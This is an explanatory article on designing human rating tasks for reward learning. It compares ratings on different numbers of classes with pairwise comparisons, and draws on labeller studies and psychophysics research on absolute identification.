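# Human ratings for reward learning: how many categories labellers can use consistently, and what defining each category changes

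## What a labeller does when rating behaviour

Reinforcement learning methods train an AI system (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Usually a programmer writes the formula that produces the reward. In reward learning, the programmer instead collects human judgments of the agent's behaviour and fits a formula to them. One of the simplest kinds of judgment is a rating, in which a person looks at one piece of behaviour and puts it in a category such as "bad" or "good". Whoever sets up such a task has to decide how many categories to offer and what to tell people about each.

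White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used close to the simplest form of the task. A labeller watches a one-to-two-second video of Cheetah, a simulated robot that should run to the right as fast as possible, and picks a category for it without seeing a second video for comparison. Then the next video appears. Labellers don't need to know anything about robots or learning algorithms. Participants in the user study had no prior knowledge of the simulated environments, so the researchers first showed them sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour.

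### Why anyone learns a reward from people

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function would measure how well the egg is scrambled. A programmer can write a rough substitute, but the agent will then maximise that and may score very well without doing what anybody wanted.

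A reward formula can look sensible and still fail in a situation its writer did not consider. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that penalises collisions and encourages the agent to follow a planned path. If an obstacle sits on the path, the two parts of the reward conflict, and the agent may settle on something unsafe. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes reward design in practice as informal trial and error, in which people adjust the formula until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. Someone who works this way is already judging behaviour by eye, so recording those judgments and learning the formula from them seems a fairly small step.

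A person could guide an agent more directly, by demonstrating the task or by rewarding each step, but both methods have problems. Few people can steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, though most would recognise a good one. Christiano and colleagues rule out rewarding each step because their agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much of a person's time. They instead use a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written reward. People label a small sample of behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest.

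### The loop

Training then goes round in a loop:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts segments out of the recording. A segment is a short clip of the agent's behaviour. To the program it is a list of states and actions (50 time steps long in White and colleagues' experiments), and to the labeller it is a video.
2. The labeller judges the segments.
3. The program fits the reward model to the judgments. The model gives a number to each state and action, and the sum of these numbers over a segment is the segment's return. (Some methods, White and colleagues' among them, count later rewards for less.) Fitting means adjusting the model until segments that the labeller thought better have higher returns.
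4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's numbers. Any ordinary algorithm can do this; *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names three standard ones, PPO, A2C and SAC.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, which gives new segments to label.

The labeller gives one judgment for the whole segment, while the reward model has to score every step in it. The model can learn which steps deserved the credit only by fitting many segments at once. A wrong label therefore adds error to the training signal for all fifty steps.

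Some methods leave out the last step. In the offline setting, people label a fixed collection of segments once, and the agent trains on the resulting reward model. Those labels may cover only what the early policy did, so as the policy changes, the agent can get into situations that the reward model has had little training on. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all their labels at the start of training, and in the video game Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. They concluded that labelling should continue while the agent trains.

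The segments a labeller rates change over the course of the work. The first ones come from an untrained policy and mostly show flailing. If training goes well, the later ones show something much closer to running.

### Categories and the boundaries between them

Christiano and colleagues' labellers made pairwise comparisons, judging which of two segments was better. White and colleagues' labellers gave absolute ratings, judging each item by itself and assigning it to a category, or rating class, on a fixed scale. White and colleagues number the classes from 0, the worst, to *n* − 1, the best, where *n* is the number of classes. They also suggest names for the classes, such as "bad" and "good" for two classes, or "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good" for five.

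How does a labeller get from a video to one of five words? Statisticians have a standard way to picture it, which *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) sets out for survey answers. Behind the answer lies a continuous score that nobody observes. Ordered cut-points divide the range of this score, and the answer depends on which two cut-points the score falls between. Applied to ratings, the hidden score is how good the segment seems to the labeller, and a cut-point is a class boundary, the level of quality at which the labeller moves from one class to the next. Five classes need four boundaries, and in general *n* classes need *n* − 1. (White and colleagues' own notation has *n* + 1 boundaries, but two of these are just the fixed ends of the scale.)

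Suppose a labeller's sense of quality runs from 0 to 100, and the boundaries between categories sit at 10, 20, 30 and 80. A segment that feels like a 28 is "ok" and one that feels like a 32 is "good", although the labeller can hardly tell them apart. A segment at 78 is also "good", though it is far better than the one at 32. The screen doesn't show the boundaries, so unless the instructions tie them to something visible, the labeller has to remember all four from one segment to the next.

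This is a statistical model, and real labellers may do something messier. Wu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that a person rating a segment also judges how far it is from an internal quality threshold. They use this assumption to justify their method's design, but they did not test it on people, because their experiments used synthetic ratings. The model is still useful because it lets us define precisely the ways ratings can go wrong.

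The classes on a rating scale have an order, but they need not have equal widths. In the example, "ok" covers 10 points of quality and "good" covers 50. A scale that gives only the order is an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps in the number stand for equal steps in the thing measured. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) points out that a satisfaction scale of 1 to 5 could be relabelled as A to E, or as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information. The average rating would be quite different under the new numbers, which is a good reason to be suspicious of averages of ratings.

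The two kinds of scale are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues write that a rating of 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1, which is true of the class numbers but may be false of quality. With the boundaries above, and classes numbered from 0, segments at 15, 35 and 85 fall in classes 1, 3 and 4. The class 3 segment is 50 points from the class 4 segment but only 20 from the class 1 segment. Kharyal and colleagues deliberately gave some of their simulated rating classes uneven widths to distinguish more finely among poor behaviour early in training. For one walking task, the lowest class at the start covered 10 points of the simulator's score and the highest covered 200.

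### Four ways to be inconsistent

"Inconsistent ratings" can mean at least four things, and they have different remedies.

The simplest kind of error is random. A labeller looks away for a second, or means "good" and hits the key for "ok". Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their model of comparisons by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, because people keep making some mistakes however large the difference in quality becomes. With two options, half of the random answers will be right, so this amounts to a 5% error rate even on the most obvious pairs. In a subtler form of random error, the labeller's sense of quality varies. A segment that felt like a 28 on the first viewing may feel like a 31 on the second, and cross the boundary between two categories.

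Drift is a gradual change in a labeller's class boundaries during the work. In the first ten minutes nearly every robot falls over, and one that manages a single clumsy stride looks "good". An hour later the labeller has seen robots run, and the same stride is "ok" at best. In the example, the boundary at 30 gradually moves up to 45. Training encourages this drift because the labeller sees better behaviour as the agent improves. Kharyal and colleagues relate it to "response shift" and "recalibration", terms from research on how people rate their own fatigue and quality of life, where internal standards also move over time. White and colleagues mention limited attention span and fatigue, and concede that ratings may not stay consistent during learning. A tired labeller could drift or make more slips.

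Labellers may also draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Two labellers might both feel that a segment is a 35, but if one calls anything above 30 "good" and the other requires a 50, they will give different ratings despite agreeing on how well the robot did. Some statistical models assume this doesn't happen. The categorical model in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) uses the same thresholds for every rater, so it treats any difference between two people's ratings as a difference in the quality they perceived. That assumption looks doubtful when people choose their own scales. Kharyal and colleagues let their eight participants do so, and the number of classes used ranged from 4 to 12. A 3 from one participant may not mean the same as a 3 from another, and the researchers warn users of the data against comparing the raw numbers directly.

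Finally, labellers may have different ideas of what is good, and then they disagree about the order of the segments as well as where to put the boundaries between categories. For example, two research teams wrote different instructions for Reacher, a simulated arm that should bring its tip to a target. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers that being near the target for a while and far away for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Kharyal and colleagues told theirs that reaching the target once and then leaving is better than failing to approach it, and that slow, controlled movement is better than fast movement. Suppose one arm moves calmly to the target and then wanders off, while another hovers halfway for the whole segment. The hovering arm is better under the first set of instructions, but the other is plausibly better under the second. Moving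 the category boundaries cannot reconcile labellers who hold these two views.

Random error and drift reduce within-rater consistency, which is how often one labeller gives the same item the same rating on different occasions. Personal boundaries between categories and personal ideas of quality need not affect it. But because these differ between labellers, between-rater consistency, which is how often different labellers give the same item the same rating, can be poor even if each labeller is perfectly consistent.

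It can be hard to tell which of these is at work from a single pass of ratings. Kharyal and colleagues report that participants frequently gave different ratings to segments with similar scores under the simulator's own reward, and they take this as a sign that people have preferences the reward does not capture. They may well be right, but a slip or a drifting boundary would produce the same pattern, and telling these explanations apart would require repeated ratings of the same segments.

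### The claim about too many classes

White and colleagues comment on an experiment in which one of the authors rated Cheetah segments on scales of two to eight classes. They write that it is more intuitive to give each class a physical meaning when there are few classes. With an overly large number, "it becomes difficult to assign such physical meanings", so users will find it harder to rate consistently.

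One claim is that labellers rate inconsistently when there are too many classes, and another is that this happens because they run out of distinct meanings for the classes.

They do not define "physical meaning". The term most naturally means a description of what belongs in the class, based on things a labeller can see. Kharyal and colleagues' guidance for Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward, shows what this could look like. From worst to best, the behaviours are falling over immediately, standing briefly before falling, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row without falling. These descriptions would work well for four classes, but it is much less obvious what one would write for eight. One could add names such as "fairly good" and "quite good", but labellers could not tell from the names where one class stops and the next begins.

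White and colleagues offer the second claim as an explanation, but they did not test it. Testing it would have required keeping the number of classes fixed and varying how well the labeller could describe each one. Their evidence for the first claim is indirect, because they measured the trained agent's performance and left measuring labellers' consistency to future work.

There is an obvious alternative explanation, and the difference matters for anyone designing a scale. More classes mean more boundaries in the same range of quality, so a labeller whose impressions vary slightly will cross a boundary more often, however well the instructions describe each class. If White and colleagues are right, better descriptions should make a longer scale usable. If this variation is the main cause, better descriptions will help only to the extent that they make the labeller's impression of the segment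 more consistent.

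## Deciding between ratings and pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problems with class boundaries because they have no classes. The labeller watches two segments and picks the better one, so it doesn't matter where their "ok" ends and their "good" begins, or whether that point has moved during the day. Two labellers with different ideas of good behaviour will still disagree about the order. Comparisons can also take longer than ratings, and they don't record how good each segment is.

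### What each task asks of the labeller

A rater has to judge each segment against a remembered standard, though psychologists disagree about how people do this. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that rating is still a kind of comparison. Someone scoring words for positivity has to place "good" between "okay" and "great" without seeing either of those words.

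In a comparison, the labeller judges two clips against each other, so they don't need to remember a scale. But they have to watch both clips, and choosing gets harder the more alike the clips are. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

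Pairs of similar segments are hard to compare, and they are probably common in reward learning because segments from the same policy tend to look the same. With ratings, a labeller can call two nearly identical segments "bad" without deciding which is better. Rating is hard when a segment falls near the boundary between two classes.

### How much one answer conveys

Information theory gives a rough way to compare ratings with pairwise comparisons. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison without ties conveys at most one bit, while a rating on *n* classes conveys at most log₂(*n*) bits, which is 1 for two classes, 2.3 for five and 3 for eight. White and colleagues cite the one-bit limit on comparisons as one reason to prefer ratings.

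These are upper limits, and a rating reaches its limit only if the labeller uses all the classes equally often and makes no mistakes. Early in training, most segments are bad. If the labeller rates 90% of them "bad" and 10% "good", a two-class rating conveys at most 0.47 bits. Comparisons avoid this problem when the two segments appear in random order, because the better one is equally likely to be on the left or the right, even when both are bad.

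Unlike ratings, comparisons also cannot record that two segments are both bad, only that one is better than the other. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because if every segment improved by the same amount, every comparison would come out the same. This may not matter much for the agent when all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward then does not change which policy is best. It matters more when an episode can end early, since an agent that gets a positive reward at every step has a reason to keep the episode going, whatever it is doing. It also matters to the person running the training, who wants to know whether the best behaviour so far is good enough to stop training. White and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on comparisons may more easily get stuck on behaviour that is only better than its near alternatives, but they did not test this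 separately.

However, ratings don't rank segments within a class. Two segments rated "good" may differ greatly in quality, and a single comparison would easily show which is better. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore learn a less refined reward.

### Speed and effort

White and colleagues ran a user study with 20 people. Seven trained Cheetah, seven trained a swimming robot, and six tried to teach Hopper a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order with a ten-minute break between. On average, they gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. The gap was widest for Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attributed this to pairs of very similar videos.

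A rating therefore took about 4.3 seconds and a comparison about 6.9. But a comparison covers two clips, and rating both would have taken about 8.6 seconds, so participants got through video faster when comparing.

Participants found comparisons more demanding and difficult than ratings, and said they felt more insecure and discouraged while making them. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

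The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. In Cheetah the averages were similar, partly because one participant's ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while all the other runs ended above zero. White and colleagues also show that ratings consistently did better among the best three participants, but this is weak evidence because those three were chosen from seven by their results.

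The study's main limitation is that it used only two classes, so participants had just one boundary to remember and a rating could convey no more than a comparison. Ratings can carry more information than comparisons only on a longer scale, but the evidence that they are quick and easy comes from this two-class scale.

### Agreement

The most useful evidence on agreement between labellers comes from a study of paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, producing a dataset called PPAINT. The paintings were of three types, with 50 paintings and five specialists for each. The specialists first rated each of their paintings from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four narrower aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs, choosing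 the better one or calling a tie. Each specialist judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how far several people put the same items in the same order. Each expert's judgments give a ranking of the 50 paintings, and each painting then has five ranks to add up. If the experts agree completely, the top painting has a total of 5 and the bottom one a total of 250. If they disagree, the totals bunch together around 127.5. W is the spread of these totals divided by the largest spread possible:

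W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*N*³ − *N*))

Here *m* is the number of experts, *N* is the number of paintings, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their average. Complete agreement gives a W of 1. Five people ranking at random would get about 0.2.

Experts agreed more when making comparisons (Kendall's W = 0.795) than when giving ratings (W = 0.697), averaged over the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect. These values correspond to average correlations between two experts' rankings of 0.74 and 0.62, respectively. Comparisons tended to help most where quality is hard to define, as with a painting's "artistic conception".

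Some of this gap could come from the comparisons providing more data. Each expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once on each aspect. The ratings also sort 50 paintings into at most five groups, which leaves many ties. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into comparisons on the same 612 pairs, so that a painting rated 4 beats one rated 3 and equal ratings count as a tie. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly, but on only 28.7% when the outcomes came from their ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Agreement on individual pairs is probably the better guide for reward learning, where a segment may appear in only one comparison.

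The conversion equalises the number of pairs, but not the amount of work behind them. All 612 outcomes come from 50 ratings, so one careless rating can spoil about 24 of them. In total, the experts spent roughly 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons. Zhao and colleagues did not test how well the experts would have agreed after 108 hours of rating. They did test the effect of panel size, and found that a ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated 0.860 with the full panel's, compared with 0.791 for ratings.

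The experts differed widely in how they used the rating scale, even though they had reference paintings for each score beside them throughout. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons did not entirely remove personal habits, as some experts never called a tie and one called a tie on about a quarter of pairs.

The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them. Their comparisons may have been more consistent because they already knew the paintings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the design.

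PPAINT is compatible with the robot study, because White and colleagues measured speed, felt effort and the trained agent's performance, and people can find a task quick and pleasant while disagreeing with each other's answers. The speed advantage of ratings may also shrink on a longer scale. In PPAINT, the experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting and from 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair, so at least one expert took longer to rate a painting than to compare two.

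### Older experiments on scores and comparisons

Anyone with a set of scores can turn them into comparisons by checking which score is higher. But to conclude that scores are always at least as informative as comparisons is to assume that people make the same kind of errors in both tasks, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains.

They don't seem to. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. A hundred people did each task, and the researchers randomly asked them either for numbers or for comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons. Five of the tasks had known answers:

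| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people gave numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

The table also shows that the information a real comparison conveys can be well below the one-bit maximum. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a comparison of circles conveys about 0.67 bits and a comparison of spelling mistakes about 0.03.

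Scores can be the better choice even when comparisons produce fewer errors per answer. When Shah and colleagues combined five people's answers to estimate the actual quantities, scores did very slightly better for spelling mistakes (a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358), while comparisons did much better for distances (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks the researchers analysed this way.

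Shah and colleagues also worked out how the error should behave in theory. With *d* items, *n* scores and random error of variance σ² in each score, the average squared error per item is *d*σ²/*n*. For comparisons the error also shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*, but with a different constant. So once there are enough labels, which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and collecting more labels won't change it. The theorem can't be used to work out how much less noisy comparisons have to be to give the smaller error, because its upper and lower bounds on the constant differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

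These tasks required exact numbers, such as the distance between two cities, which is harder than choosing between "bad" and "good", so the results probably make short rating scales look worse than they are.

People may also judge by different criteria in the two tasks. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now long outdated language model. Thirteen people rated the answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them. The ratings and comparisons implied different preferences for about 59% of pairs.

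That figure overstates the conflict, because in most of these cases one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Outright reversals made up only 14.2% of all pairs. Some of the reversals must be ordinary disagreement, because different people did the rating and the comparing. (Zhao and colleagues cite the study as if the same people had done both.) But the criteria also sometimes changed with the method. For one pair, the people comparing preferred an answer because it was dense, and the people rating marked it down for the same reason.

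Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5, and used each model to pick answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the model trained on comparisons gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5. Anyone who tests both methods therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't favour either.

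### Differences that labellers miss

A single comparison shows which item is better but almost nothing about how much better. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing calculated that one answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Reward models infer the size of the difference from how often people choose each item. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the two returns, so an even split means the returns are equal.

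Xing argues that an even split can also mean that people did not notice the difference. One robot may damage a joint with every step, but if the damage is hard to see, about half the labellers will choose that robot.

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can get the order wrong even if most labellers are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three segments and C the worst. Labellers choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, but they choose A over C only 60% of the time, because C's fault is hard to spot next to A. If each pair appears 100 times, A wins 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 128. A model that gives each segment a single score will put B first, and collecting more comparisons with the same error rates will not correct the order.

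It is not clear how often this happens. Xing looked at 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models, and found that no single score per model could fully explain the results (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small (0.0034 bits per comparison), and pooling votes from different people on different questions could also have produced it. This is a weak reason to switch to ratings, since someone who overlooks a damaged joint will probably also rate the segment too highly.

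### Options in between

In a graded comparison, the labeller also says whether the better segment is slightly or much better. With five possible answers, from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better", each comparison conveys up to 2.3 bits, the same as a five-class rating. But as with rating classes, each labeller has to decide where "slightly" ends and "much" begins, and still can't say that both segments are bad.

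Showing two items together and asking for a rating of each would solve this last problem. Bansal and colleagues tried this with the 1-to-7 scale on 500 pairs, and the preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings 58% of the time. Mixing the two kinds of rating in one dataset would therefore be risky.

An easier option is to record how long each comparison takes. In Xing's analysis, response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap between the two options, which is small but far more than the answer carried. The task was a simple visual one, and with videos a slow answer might only mean that the labeller replayed the clip.

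In best-worst scaling, labellers see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that this is efficient because two choices among four items determine five of the six pairwise comparisons. If A is the best and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, which leaves only B against C unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times labellers chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

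Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and phrases, collecting the same total number of answers for each method. They repeatedly split each method's answers into two random halves and measured how closely the two halves' rankings of the terms agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for awkward items, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. They also showed 180 terms twice to the same raters, who gave a different rating the second time in 37% of cases.

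Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers as ratings did to reach a correlation of 0.95. But each answer involved reading four terms, so people read about 20% more terms in total. The extra reading hardly matters for short phrases, but if the items are videos, viewing may take up most of the labelling time, and the advantage of needing fewer answers could disappear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the mental effort of either task.

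Finally, one can use comparisons for the order and a few ratings to fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues did this for PPAINT:

1. For each painting type and aspect, they picked between three and six paintings on whose ratings the experts largely agreed, with average ratings around 2, 3 and 4.
2. They scored all 50 paintings from the comparisons using Elo, the system of chess ratings. A painting gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses, and the change is larger when the result is surprising.
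3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved the chosen paintings 15% of the way back towards the values that their ratings implied.
4. They used an S-shaped curve to convert the points to a scale of 1 to 5.

A different statistical model with the same fixed ratings gave scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without the fixed ratings, the average difference was 0.28 points. The scores therefore depend little on the choice of model, but they could still be wrong, since both models used the same judgments. The method uses only a few ratings, but the experts had to rate every painting to find out which ratings they agreed on. This took only 7 of the 115 hours.

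White and colleagues suggest something similar for reinforcement learning, using ratings first to give the agent a general direction and comparisons later to refine its behaviour, but they have not tested it. The order makes sense because a two-class rating can quickly separate falling from running but cannot distinguish two competent runs. However, the later comparisons would be slow if the runs look alike.

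### When to use each

Ratings are better than pairwise comparisons when a few classes are enough and labellers can easily see what belongs in each. They also suit work where many segments look alike, or where someone needs to know whether the behaviour is acceptable as well as whether it has improved. They are safer with a single labeller because different people may use the scale differently, though one labeller's boundaries may still drift.

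Pairwise comparisons are preferable to ratings when several people label without a shared scale, particularly if quality is hard to put into words. They are also useful once most segments are good and labellers need to identify the best. They work best when segments are short enough for labellers to watch two per judgement and the important differences are easy to see.

If the choice is still unclear, a small trial is worth the time. Labellers should spend equal time on each method, in random order, and judge some items twice. The organiser can then train a reward model on each set of labels and check which model better orders separate segments whose true order is known. In a simulator, the built-in score can supply that order if it measures what the labellers are supposed to judge.

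## Why consistency falls as categories are added

Psychologists have measured how many categories people can use reliably since the early 1950s, mostly with things much simpler than robot videos. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says which of a fixed set of tones it was. This is like giving an absolute rating, except that the experimenter knows the right answer and can count the errors. The results explain much of why consistency falls on longer scales, and they also show that less consistent ratings can carry more information.

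### Identifying tones

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed several of these experiments. In one, the psychologist Pollack chose tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, in equal logarithmic steps, and gave each a number. Listeners heard one tone at a time, answered with a number, and then learned the correct one. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. With five or more they made frequent mistakes, and with fourteen they made many.

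If we only counted mistakes, we would conclude that fourteen tones were worse than four. Miller instead measured how much each answer reduces the uncertainty about which tone the listener heard. If H(T) is the uncertainty about the tone beforehand, in bits, and H(T | A) is the uncertainty left once we know the answer, then the transmitted information is

I = H(T) − H(T | A)

With fourteen equally likely tones, a listener who made no mistakes would convey log₂(14) = 3.8 bits. Even if the listener is often wrong, but only by one or two numbers, the answers still convey a good part of that.

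As Pollack added tones, the transmitted information rose to about 2 bits and then levelled off at about 2.5, roughly what a listener would convey by sorting the tones into six classes without error. After that, extra tones produced more errors and almost no more information, but they did not reduce the information.

Other quantities gave similar limits. Miller reports 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of a solution and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. The average across the quantities he lists was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 perfectly distinguished categories, and most fell between 4 and 10 categories. He remarks that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer ones add little, and that this intuition seems fairly sound, at least for pitch.

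But Pollack changed the number of tones and the number of possible answers together, so his results can't separate their effects. The designer of a rating task controls only the number of answers, not how much the segments vary. Hake and Garner's pointer experiment, which Miller also describes, separated the two. The pointer could stand at 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions. Some observers could answer only with positions that actually occurred, while others could give any number from 0 to 100. Both groups conveyed almost the same information, so offering far more answers than there were positions did no harm.

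Garner suggested in 1960 that ratings convey the most information on scales with more than 20 categories. This is compatible with Miller's result, because six is the number of classes people could use *without error*. People will make errors on a scale with more classes, but their ratings may still convey slightly more information.

The pointer task was unusually easy for a long scale, though, because both ends of the scale stayed in view and the numbers between them had an obvious meaning. A labeller choosing between "fairly good" and "quite good" has neither advantage.

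### Why good hearing doesn't help

These limits are surprisingly low, because listeners who cannot reliably name one of ten tones can nearly always tell neighbouring tones apart when they hear only those two. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews an experiment in which people identified two items almost perfectly when there were no others, but did much worse when the same two were the fifth and sixth items of a larger set.

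Spreading the items further apart hardly helps either. In another experiment they describe, the tones covered 420 to 563 Hz in the narrowest condition and 363 to 652 Hz in the widest, and accuracy was almost the same. The simplest version of the boundary model, in which a hidden score with some random error falls between two cut-points, correctly predicts more errors when more boundaries divide the same range. But it also predicts that people will do much better when the range gets wider, since the same error is then smaller compared with the distance between boundaries, and this experiment did not show that improvement.

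Stewart and colleagues conclude that most of the error arises after perception, when a person turns an impression into an answer. This suggests that if labellers can already see the difference between two segments side by side, sharper videos will do little to make their ratings more consistent. The hard part is choosing a category for a segment shown alone.

People are also more accurate at the ends of a scale than in the middle. One reason is that an item at either end has a neighbour on only one side, so there are fewer similar items to confuse it with. Adding categories to a rating scale adds only middle categories, where people make the most mistakes. Practice improves accuracy somewhat but does not remove the difference between the ends and the middle.

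### Comparing each item with the last one

How do people choose a category if they cannot remember the scale well? Stewart and colleagues propose that they compare each item with the one before. In their model a listener does the following:

1. They judge how far the new tone is above or below the previous one. Traces of earlier differences contaminate this judgment.
2. They convert the difference into steps on the answer scale. If one step feels like 10 units and the new tone is 40 units higher, it is four steps up.
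3. They add those steps to the previous tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just told them.
4. Random error enters as they settle on an answer. Its size, in steps, is proportional to the number of answers still possible.

For example, suppose there are ten tones and the listener has just heard number 4. If the next tone is higher, the answer must be between 5 and 10, which leaves six possibilities. If the previous tone had been number 6, a higher tone would leave only four, and the listener's answer would vary less. Listeners rarely mistake a higher tone for a lower one, or the reverse. In Stewart and colleagues' experiment with ten tones, they did so in only 1.2% of answers.

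The main evidence for the model is that answers depend on the order of the items. People's answers lean towards the previous item, which psychologists call assimilation, and slightly away from items further back, which they call contrast. Stewart and colleagues say they know of no experiment on identifying single quantities that lacks strong effects of this kind. Similarly, a labeller would rate an average segment higher just after an excellent one than just after a terrible one.

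The previous item affects judgements even on short scales. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, found strong sequence effects when people only had to sort simple items into categories. In a related experiment, people sorted tones into "low" and "high", so they had only one boundary to remember. They were accurate only when the previous tone determined the answer. A tone lower than one already known to be low must also be low, but a tone higher than a low one could belong to either category, and people struggled to classify it. By analogy, a labeller who has just called one segment "bad" can easily classify a worse one, but may waver over one that is slightly better.

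The people in these experiments learned the right answer after each tone, so an error could not carry over through the reference point. Labellers rating robots get no such correction, so if they compare each segment with their own last rating, one overgenerous rating could push up the ones that follow. Stewart and colleagues' model does not cover this case.

Other psychologists have disputed the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could reproduce only by fitting other results less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual answers, though he conceded that the predicted improvement is too small. Two later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*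 also gave evidence against a role for relative judgment in these tasks.

People must also have some longer memory for the scale, so it seems too strong to claim that they rely only on the last item. Stewart and colleagues describe studies in which researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next, and people's answers leaned towards the previous day's scale. The dispute is mostly about how people produce their answers, but there is much less doubt that previous items influence those answers.

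### How the rest of the session shifts a rating

The previous segment is only one part of the context. A labeller also forms an impression of how good the segments are in general, and this can change what "good" means. Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how. According to the theory, people place an item by two rules at once. Under the range rule, they ask how far it lies between the worst and best items they have seen. Under the frequency rule, they ask how it ranks among them, which tends to make them use all the categories about equally often. The rating is a weighted average of the two positions:

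J = *w* × (*x* − min) / (max − min) + (1 − *w*) × (rank − 1) / (*N* − 1)

Here *x* is the item's quality, *N* is the number of items, rank 1 is the worst, and *w* is the weight on the range rule. *J* runs from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. Experiments have found this pattern with lifted weights, the sizes of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions.

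Suppose a segment has a quality of 40 out of 100, the two rules count equally, and the labeller divides J into five equal classes from "very bad" to "very good".

| Qualities of the segments in the session | Range position | Rank position | J | Rating of the segment at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, **40**, 50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | good |
| 30, **40**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 | bad |
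| 0, 30, **40**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | ok |

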